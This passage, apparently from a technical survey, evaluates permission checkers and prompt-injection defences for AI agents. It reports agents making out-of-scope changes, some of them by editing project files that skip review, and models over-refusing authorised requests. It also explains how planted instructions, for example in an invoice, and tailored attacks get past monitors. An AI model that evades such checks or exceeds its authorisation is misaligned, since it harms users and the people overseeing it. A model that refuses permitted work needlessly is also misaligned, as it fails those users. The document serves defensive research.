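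#### A reviewer that reads tool outputs

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and its access to the network. A second agent reviews an action only when Codex needs to go outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only access, but rarely does.

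This reviewer could compare a job number with the list of jobs that the agent retrieved, which Claude Code's checker cannot do. But text planted in that list could reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against how clearly the user authorised it, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

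Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. Since users sometimes approve requests carelessly, it may have been right to deny a few of the remaining 0.9 per cent. The reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. It stopped 99.3 per cent of synthetic injection cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to actions that were not serious enough to block.

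OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7 per cent on overeager actions is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. OpenAI was also measuring its own product, and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised.

Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, as Claude Code does, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then takes the approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

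#### Labels in place of the full text

A checker can receive labels showing where values came from instead of reading whole tool outputs. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), ordinary software labels each argument of a proposed call. The label is "user" if the value appears word for word in the user's request, the name of a tool if the agent copied the value from that tool's output, and "model" if it appears in neither. The checker should accept a value from a tool only if the user asked the agent to get it from that source. A request to pay the bill in a particular file would therefore authorise an account number from that file, but not one from an unrelated email. The checker may also receive an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source, so a small amount of planted text could still reach it.

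ToolFence uses rules to decide most calls, and a model judges only those the rules don't cover. Before the task begins, a model turns the user's request into rules that specify which tools are permitted and where each sensitive argument may come from. Software then checks every call against them. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, on a benchmark that combines injections with false entries in the agent's memory, the attack success rate was 45.4 per cent without a defence and 5.1 per cent with ToolFence. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on arguments, the rate rose to 24.0 per cent. A version in which a model judged every call had a rate of 7.0 per cent and took twice as long as the full system.

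Labels solve the invoice problem only if the attacker's account number comes from a source other than the invoice. If the attacker has added a line to the invoice, both account numbers come from the same file and have the same label. Li and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested ToolFence on 285 unauthorised calls. It let five through, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

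### Comparing actions with the user's goal

OpenAI also offers a simpler check, *Prompt Injection Detection*, that developers can add to their own agents. A model compares each proposed tool call, and later the tool's output, with the user's goal. It gives a confidence from 0 to 1 that the call or output does not fit the goal, and the software flags anything above a threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the check would flag a proposal to wire money or a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

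The check deliberately does not flag reasonable actions that help with the goal, so it tests whether an action is relevant, which is a weaker requirement than authorisation. It could pass an agent that deletes remote branches when asked to clean up branches, or one that pays the wrong account when asked to pay an invoice.

OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action or output. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the check caught 98.6 per cent of the misaligned cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that rate, despite an AUROC of 0.943. OpenAI's sample case is an agent that looks up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. If the other cases are as obvious, the results are poor evidence of how well the check catches actions that fit the task but go too far. The default model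 takes about 1.5 seconds per check, so checking both the call and its output would add about three seconds to every tool call.

AlignmentCheck also compares an agent's behaviour with the user's goal, but it reads the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold from their checkers. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of Meta's open-source collection of safeguards and called it "still experimental". Meta's *AlignmentCheck* explains that the tool uses a language model, guided by a few worked examples, to check the agent's reasoning and actions for a change of purpose.

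Reading the agent's reasoning can expose an attack before the agent proposes a harmful call. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and a travel site contains a planted instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. AlignmentCheck can stop the agent when it begins to summarise the chat history, which has nothing to do with planning the trip. A check on tool calls would have to wait for the web request that sends the summary.

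The model first describes what the agent did, then compares it with the task and gives a verdict. In Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment as requested but then tries to attach a malicious file to the confirmation email, and AlignmentCheck refers the case to a person. On Meta's own test data, AlignmentCheck caught 83 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the research.

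The drawback of AlignmentCheck is that it reads the agent's explanations, and an agent that has accepted a planted instruction may explain convincingly why the instruction belongs to the task. Anthropic removed the agent's prose for this reason. It regards the two approaches as complementary. Checking actions can catch a harmful call even if the agent hides its reasons. When the calls look harmless, checking the agent's reasoning can still reveal a harmful purpose.

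### Intent contracts

In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the checker see a short statement of the agent's intent and take away the agent's tools. For each step, the agent submits a contract of at most 100 words that states which objects it wants to change, how, and why the user's request covers the change. The contract must also quote the user exactly, and software rejects it if the quoted words do not appear in the user's messages.

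A smaller, trusted model then decides which part of the step the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. Wang and colleagues call this model trusted because they assume it tries to follow the user, though it can still make mistakes. The tool's output goes to the agent, which plans the next step. The trusted model receives only the size of the output and whether the call ran without an error, so it never reads text that an attacker may have planted.

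Because the trusted model writes the call, it can carry out only the authorised part of a step. A reviewer that can only approve or refuse a whole command has to block the authorised part along with the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an extra request to the agent's copy of the user's message. The system completed the user's real task in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, and in 16 with a reviewer that saw the agent's stated intent and its command. Neither version carried out the extra request.

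Contracts did not make the system better at choosing the right objects. Wang and colleagues compared contracts with two reviewers on 96 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, using a strong model as the agent. One reviewer saw the stated intent and the other, like Claude Code's checker, did not. They had added a sentence to each request to explain an unclear environment name, but many requests were still vague about which objects the user meant.

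| | Runs that changed anything | Runs with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Reviewer without stated intent | 58 | 25 | 32 |
| Reviewer with stated intent | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| Intent contracts | 64 | 29 | 35 |

In every row, 40 to 49 per cent of the runs that changed something included an unauthorised change. The designs differed mainly in how often the agent acted. Before the sentence was added, the reviewer that was given the stated intent seemed much safer, with unauthorised changes in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 10 for the other reviewer. But the agent also changed something in only 9 runs with that reviewer, compared with 20 with the other.

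All the unauthorised changes in the table came from requests that covered a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The trusted model could confirm that the user had written those words, but not that the jobs named in the contract were stale or belonged to the user. Telling the model to decline when unsure did not help, with 30 unauthorised runs after the instruction was added and 29 before, because a contract that named particular jobs and quoted the user correctly gave the model no reason for doubt.

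The contract for each step listed every object that the system changed, rightly or wrongly, so a person could find the mistakes afterwards by comparing the contracts with the request. Tasks took a median of 210 seconds with contracts, 74 with the reviewer without stated intent, and 25 with no check. Wang and colleagues tested only one pair of models and did not test injections or an agent that was trying to deceive the checker.

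They suggest letting the trusted side check the agent's choice of objects against the environment. This may help only when the request is clear enough. Yang and colleagues found that tool outputs reduced misses overall only after the request stated which objects the agent was allowed to change.

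## How accurate authorisation judgements are

To measure how often a permission checker is right, researchers have to know which actions the user authorised, and users rarely spell that out. Anthropic estimated its checker's miss rate of 17 per cent from 52 actions that its staff had already recognised as overeager. Other researchers have since written their own requests and decided in advance what the agent may change. They found much higher miss rates, partly because the requests often left out limits they had in mind.

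### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. The tasks are deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request has a reference answer that lists the objects the agent may change. An action that changes any other object is out of scope.

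The requests vary in how precisely they identify the jobs to cancel. The clearest name a single job. Others refer to "my stale job" for one ticket or "my stale jobs" for a range of tickets. The vaguest refer to "the stale jobs" for that range. The reference answer is the same with or without "my", so the agent should leave other people's jobs alone even when the user hasn't specified whose jobs to cancel.

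In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran the requests through Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. It attempted 253 changes:

| Actions | Out of scope | Of these, allowed | Authorised | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Reviewed by the checker | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |

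The file edits arise because the benchmark simulates its services by keeping the list of jobs or stored files in an ordinary file inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command, it edited that file instead, and Claude Code does not review edits inside the project. On most real systems, editing a project file would not delete anything from cloud storage, so the overall miss rate of 81.0 per cent probably exaggerates this problem. Unreviewed edits do matter for projects whose files control live infrastructure.

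The second row is a better measure of the checker's judgement. The checker blocked 30 per cent of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and 32 per cent of the authorised ones, so authorisation hardly affected its decisions. The system's impact had more effect. The false-block rate for all actions rose from 9.2 per cent on low-impact systems to 34.8 per cent on high-impact ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent.

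Auto mode therefore made little difference to the outcome. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission check. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once and used a language model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

### Three products on the same tasks

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. They recorded all actions that reached a checker and labelled each one by comparing its targets with the reference answer.

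| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Again, the checkers did not reliably distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code blocked 46 per cent of out-of-scope actions and 37 per cent of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorised ones.

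Each checker judged only the actions of its own agent, so the table cannot be used to rank the products. The samples are also small. For 13 misses in 24 independent actions, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate is about 35 to 72 per cent. A checker's verdicts can also change between runs. When Yang and colleagues later submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

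Most out-of-scope actions followed vague requests. When the request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3 per cent of requests. When the request gave a range of tickets without the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code proposed out-of-scope actions for 31 per cent of requests, and Codex for 75 per cent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger set of 2,208 requests, with confirmation turned off. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

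Yang and colleagues also ran 244 AgentDojo cases with planted instructions. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so the test could not measure a miss rate. The false-block rates were about 12 per cent for Claude Code, 0.7 per cent for Codex and 13 per cent for Qwen Code.

### Stronger models and more context

A checker might approve an out-of-scope action because its model is too weak, because it lacks facts about the target, or because it lacks information about the limits of the request. Yang and colleagues tested these explanations by resubmitting the recorded actions without executing them and changing one condition at a time.

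In the first test, each checker's model was replaced with a stronger one from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused all 197 requests for a second-stage review, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On 224 authorised actions from the AgentDojo cases, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

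Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same 227 actions, using a procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. The models missed between 29 and 87 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. The model that best distinguished these from authorised actions still missed 29 per cent of them and blocked 30 per cent of the authorised ones.

More information about the targets did not reduce misses either. The average miss rate across the models was 58 per cent when the checker received only the request and the tool calls, 62 per cent when it also received tool outputs, and 59 per cent when it also received each target's current owner, status and other attributes. The extra facts did help the checkers recognise harmless actions, and the false-block rate fell from 25 to 16 per cent.

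The averages combine opposite effects. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80 to 56 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36 to 53 per cent. A developer therefore cannot assume that a longer record will help a particular checker.

### Stating the scope

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that forbade the action appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files. A checker could look up who owned the files, but nothing in its input indicated that ownership mattered.

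Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request. For the experiment files, it permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user, Alex, and to the authentication component. The statement gave conditions and did not list the permitted files, so the checker still had to work out whether each target met them. The checkers then judged the same actions again:

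| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for misses cover all 143 actions, and the range for Codex comes from two runs. Both error rates fell, whereas a checker that had only become stricter would have missed less but wrongly blocked more. However, the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

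The effect also appeared in all ten settings of the common procedure, where the average miss rate fell from 58 to 9 per cent. Tool outputs now helped as well, cutting the rate to 2 per cent, and the targets' attributes cut it to 1 per cent.

To judge whether an agent may cancel a job, a checker may need both the stated scope and earlier tool outputs. The command contains only the job's identifier, while the job's owner and component may appear only in the output of an earlier search. The models missed 55 per cent of out-of-scope cancellations under the original requests and 60 per cent with the scope stated but no tool outputs. With both, they missed 4 per cent. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold tool outputs from their checkers, and cancellations of this kind accounted for six of their nine remaining misses.

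Codex's reviewer does read tool outputs, but it approved many of the remaining out-of-scope actions despite rating their authorisation as low. In the second run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it classed as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it classed as medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, the reviewer's explanation included the action being reversible or limited. More information would not prevent such misses, so OpenAI would have to change how the reviewer weighs authorisation against risk.

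Scope statements helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks from the beginning with the statements in place, and none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex and from 21 to 49 per cent for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished because its checker refused its repeated attempts to write to memory files.

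### Bad judgement or missing information

The original miss rates of 54 to 93 per cent mostly reflect rules that the checkers never received. A human colleague asked to cancel "the stale jobs" for certain tickets might well cancel everybody's. Some of the missed actions may not even have been wrong, since no real user decided that the request covered only one person's jobs. The 132 actions broke limits that the checkers had no way to find, so they do not fit Ji and colleagues' description of their reference answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each request.

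The approvals were still arguably bad judgement, because a checker can block an action when the user's meaning is unclear, so that the agent has to ask. Anthropic instructs its checker to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. By that standard, the checker should have stopped an agent that picked a colleague's job, whether or not the request mentioned ownership.

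The same standard would also stop much of the authorised work. If a request does not establish whose jobs the agent may cancel, it does not clearly permit cancelling the user's own jobs either. Unless somebody supplies the missing limit, a checker can miss fewer unauthorised actions only by blocking more authorised ones too. Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how many interruptions this would cause.

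The first set of miss rates is therefore best read as the risk of giving an agent a vague request and relying on the checker to contain the agent. The second set, 8 to 26 per cent, is closer to a measure of judgement. Neither set predicts the miss rate in everyday use, because AmPermBench uses deliberately vague requests and places forbidden objects next to permitted ones. Yang and colleagues also wrote the scope statements from the reference answers, so every statement was complete and correct. Real users would probably forget some limits and get others wrong, and nobody has tested the checkers on statements with such gaps and errors.

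#### Clearer rules for the checker

Clearer limits also help when they are in the checker's rules instead of the user's request. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that answer each question with a probability and write no text. Each question was whether a tool call fell under a particular rule, such as one against permanently deleting data. Beno first gave the models a one-sentence definition of each rule, then added examples of what it did and did not cover.

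The examples raised detection on all 23 models tested, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false positives on 21. With them, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2 per cent of rule violations, up from 89.3 per cent. The share of harmless actions that it would have interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent. The 30.6 per cent figure is high because the model checked every action against 23 rules. Its false-positive rate was only 2.5 per cent per rule, but if false positives on each rule were independent, 23 rules with that rate would interrupt 44 per cent of harmless actions.

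Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells a product that uses such models. Language models wrote the test cases and their labels. The added examples drew on the same rulebook as the labels, so, as with the scope statements, they included distinctions that the scoring depended on. Detection also improved on 16 new scenarios for 22 of the 23 models. The test did not cover whether the user had consented to an action, so it supports only the general point that a model judges better when it is told where the limits are.

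### When only the authorisation changes

A direct test of judgement keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence that it is authorised. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 135 pairs of cases built this way to test agents that decide for themselves, with no separate checker. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified member of staff in the first case and an outsider whose identity the system could not confirm in the second. The agent passes only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second.

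Without any information about authorisation, the two versions in each pair look identical to the model. The ten models passed 5.8 per cent of pairs, only through random variation in their answers. When Siu and colleagues labelled the source of each document and listed what the user was allowed to do, the models passed 49 per cent. Missing information therefore caused many of the failures here too, but the models still failed about half of the pairs when they had it.

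Many of the remaining failures came from excessive caution. Even with full information, the models failed to carry out 37 per cent of authorised requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said that the material was sensitive, for example because it concerned personnel. Software that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the pass rate only to 63 per cent, because it cannot make an agent carry out an authorised request. Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

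#### AuthorizationPairs

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same idea to separate checkers. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has fifty scenarios, each with one fixed action and four sets of evidence, two that permit the action and two that forbid it. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A checker that always approves or always blocks gets half of the cases right.

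Three people with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest. Jing and colleagues then tested eight checkers on 160 of the cases:

| Checker | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Permitted actions allowed (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
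| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two checkers made no errors, so a model can judge authorisation accurately when given the policy and all the relevant evidence. Qwen3Guard allowed nearly everything because it checks for harmful content, which an unauthorised refund doesn't contain. Jing and colleagues included it to show that a content filter cannot replace a permission checker.

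The perfect scores were not fully repeated on a harder test of 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software. The software's own decisions served as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1 per cent of the requests correctly. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including one from an employee to view an expense claim they had submitted. Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

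#### Blocks that were not decisions

A checker can also block unauthorised actions because it malfunctions. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to support each verdict with a structured list of findings, and none of the 80 forbidden actions went ahead. However, the model denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, its answer was in a broken format, and the software blocked the action because it could not read a verdict. The same fault blocked most of the permitted actions, and only 10 of those 80 went ahead.

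When Jing and colleagues forced the model to use the correct format, it still allowed no forbidden actions and let 71 permitted ones through. In three repeat runs with more random sampling, it allowed six, zero and three forbidden actions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's refusals had the same effect as the broken answers. A low miss rate therefore means little without the false-block rate and the number of cases where the checker gave no verdict.

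Adding a second checker can also cause many permitted requests to be rejected. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the access-control requests. Requiring GPT-OSS Safeguard to agree prevented that error but blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

### Attacks by outside testers

AmPermBench used honest requests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported two tests of auto mode that used attacks. The first, a two-week pilot by Apollo Research, covered general failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Among the attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved checker caught about half of those the original had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught.

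Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the original miss rate, *m*. The new rate is roughly

0.5*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*)

If the original checker missed 12 per cent of the unseen attacks, the same share it missed across all attacks, the improved one would miss about 7.8 per cent. If the original missed less than about 4 per cent, the improved one would do worse. Anthropic does not report how often the improved checker wrongly blocks ordinary work.

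Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises two questions that affect any such score. The first is when a checker should step in. It could block a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early leaves more chances to prevent harm but stops more harmless work. The second is what counts as informed consent when a user leaves an agent working for hours or days.

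#### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the models against indirect prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 attack scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and tried each one ten times on every model. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Attack success, no permission checks | Attack success, automatic review |
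|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Zero successes do not prove that the true attack success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5 per cent of the time is

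*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 independent attempts, the upper limit is about 0.4 per cent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, because an attack that fails once will often fail again. In the extreme case, where an attack either always works or never works in a given scenario, ten attempts give no more information than one, so *n* is 72 and the limit rises to about 4.1 per cent. The upper limit on the true rate for scenarios of this kind is therefore somewhere between 0.4 and 4.1 per cent. Testing three models does not narrow this range much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

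The test also reveals little about how much auto mode contributed, because the models themselves resisted almost every attack. If the unguarded average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09 per cent corresponds to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a checker that did nothing would have had about a 14 per cent chance of a perfect result, even if every attempt were independent.

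The Codex results are more informative about a checker. Automatic review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720, or by about 70 per cent. However, the gap between the two products comes mostly from the models, since the Claude models had a lower attack success rate without safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol had with its reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

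Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the models or checkers in the test. Browser tests by Chen and colleagues showed that attackers do far better when they can revise their text against the target. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode in about 80 per cent of attempts by exploiting the agent's working environment, without planting instructions for the model to follow.

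## How the checks combine in one pipeline

Each check misses some attacks, so developers usually run several in a row. An attack then has to get past all of them, but a false alarm from any one can interrupt a legitimate task.

### The invoice, check by check

Suppose the banking agent opens an invoice for 1,200 that contains the planted line. The detector scores the text first. Gentyala (2025) reports in *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls* that Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and its smaller version takes 19.

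If the detector misses the line, the model may still ignore it. This adds no delay, because the model has to read the invoice anyway.

If the model obeys the injected instruction, it proposes a payment to the attacker's account, and fixed rules check the call. The supplier list in the earlier policy would stop the payment, but a limit on the amount alone might not. Microsoft found that typical rule sets take less than a millisecond to check each call.

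The permission checker needs another model call, which took about 1.5 seconds in OpenAI's simplest version. In Anthropic's two-stage checker, both stages read nearly the same input, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. The checker may not help in this example, because it doesn't have the invoice, which is needed to identify the right account.

The user's review comes last, because an answer may take hours if the user is away. But the user can look up an earlier invoice or phone the supplier, which none of the automatic checks can do.

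This order puts the fast checks first, so the slow ones run only on the calls that remain. It also prevents any model from overturning a denial by a fixed rule.

### Multiplying the misses

If the software drops every text that the detector flags, the chance that one attack succeeds is

attack success rate = *m* × *o* × *a*

Here *m* is the detector's miss rate, *o* is the chance that the model obeys an injection the detector missed, and *a* is the chance that the action checks allow the resulting call. Suppose *m* is 20 per cent and *o* and *a* are each 10 per cent. Of 1,000 attacks, 200 reach the model, the model obeys 20 of them, and the action checks let 2 harmful calls run, so the attack success rate is 0.2 per cent.

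This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so that an injection that gets past the detector is no more likely than any other to succeed at the next stage. Published rates usually come from separate tests, which cannot show whether that is true. Suppose instead that the 1,000 attacks are a mixture of 800 crude ones and 200 that someone has tailored to look like part of the user's task:

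| | Crude (800) | Tailored (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Model obeys | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Action checks allow | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Attack gets past all three | 0.003% | 12.8% | 2.6% |

The three stages have the same overall rates as before, but 2.6 per cent of attacks now succeed, thirteen times the first estimate. Nearly all the successes are tailored attacks, which tend to defeat every stage. An attacker who sent only tailored attacks would succeed 12.8 per cent of the time, and would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

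Biswas found that softer wording got more injections past detectors but made the model less likely to obey them. An attack's success rate against the whole pipeline could therefore be lower than the product of its success rates at each stage. However, an attacker who can test the whole pipeline will look for wording that passes every stage.

Anthropic argues that its two layers are much harder to beat together than separately, because its permission checker never reads the text that hijacked the agent. This removes one cause of joint failure, but it does not help when the harmful action resembles what the user asked for. A payment to the wrong account can get past both the model and the checker because the user wanted a payment.

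### LlamaFirewall's results from 2025

In April 2025, Chennabasappa and colleagues published one of the first tests of an injection detector and an action check together. They ran Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, separately and combined, on AgentDojo with ten different models as the agent. Gentyala gives the results:

| | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.63% | 47.73% |
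| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Prompt Guard 2 alone left 43 per cent of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck alone left 16 per cent. If their failures had been independent, the two together would have left 7 per cent, and the attack success rate would have been about 1.23 per cent. The measured rate was 1.75 per cent, so some attacks were hard for both to catch. AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate by 84 per cent on its own, but by only 77 per cent once the detector had stopped the easier attacks.

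AlignmentCheck caused most of the lost utility. Adding it to the detector lowered utility by 4.3 percentage points, while adding the detector to AlignmentCheck lowered it by only 0.4 points and stopped about two fifths of the attacks that AlignmentCheck had missed. The detector was therefore worth including even alongside the stronger check.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the attacks were static and the agents completed fewer than half of their tasks even without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 completed 89 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even though it had no defence.

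### How false alarms add up

For an honest task, each check is another chance of an interruption. If a task reads *n* outputs and takes *k* actions that need review, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ(1 − *b*)ᵏ

where *f* is the detector's false-positive rate and *b* is the action check's false-block rate. With twenty outputs and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector alone gives an 18 per cent chance of a false alarm. Adding ten reviewed actions at Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent raises it to 21 per cent. At 8.5 per cent, the rate for the first stage of Anthropic's checker alone, it would be 66 per cent.

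A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring two checks to agree before blocking an action, but this lets more harmful actions through. Suppose two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless ones. If either can block an action, together they miss 1 per cent and wrongly block 9.75 per cent. If both have to agree, they miss 19 per cent and wrongly block 0.25 per cent. Anthropic's two-stage checker blocks an action only if both stages agree.

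False blocks from fixed rules do not fit this formula well because they are not random. A policy that blocks the first payment to a new supplier will block every attempt until someone adds the supplier to the list.

### What to do after a flag

The harm an error does depends on how the software responds. Meta's LlamaFirewall drops a web page that its detector flags, which protects even a model that would have followed the injected instructions. A false alarm does little harm if the page was one of ten search results, but it ends the task if the flagged text was an invoice the agent needed.

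Claude Code instead passes the text on with a warning. A false alarm then costs almost nothing, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more injections. However, a correct alarm no longer guarantees protection, because the model may obey despite the warning. If *w* is the chance that it does, the share of injections it obeys rises from *m* × *o* to

*m* × *o* + (1 − *m*) × *w*

If *m* is 20 per cent and *o* is 10 per cent, as before, and we assume *w* is 3 per cent, the share rises from 2 to 4.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that models often follow injections they can recognise when asked, so *w* may not be small.

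When an action check denies a call, the agent can try another approach. Anthropic says this makes false blocks tolerable. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent gives a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block. If every false block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail, but the agent usually needs only one retry after a denial. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a similar check that returns an empty result and a warning that the agent should continue with the user's task.

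But a hijacked agent can try again too. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the check, the chance of at least one success would be 27 per cent after three attempts and 88 per cent after twenty. Claude Code's limits on denials therefore also restrict such attempts.

Stopping the agent at the first alarm, as AlignmentCheck does, prevents those further attempts. But a false alarm then ends the task and may leave it half done, for example after the agent has paid a bill but before it has recorded the payment. Stopping at the first alarm suits checks that rarely raise false alarms and actions that are irreversible.

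Asking a person avoids both problems in principle. The person can allow a harmless action and refuse a harmful one, so more false alarms from the check are acceptable. This works only if the person reads the requests carefully.

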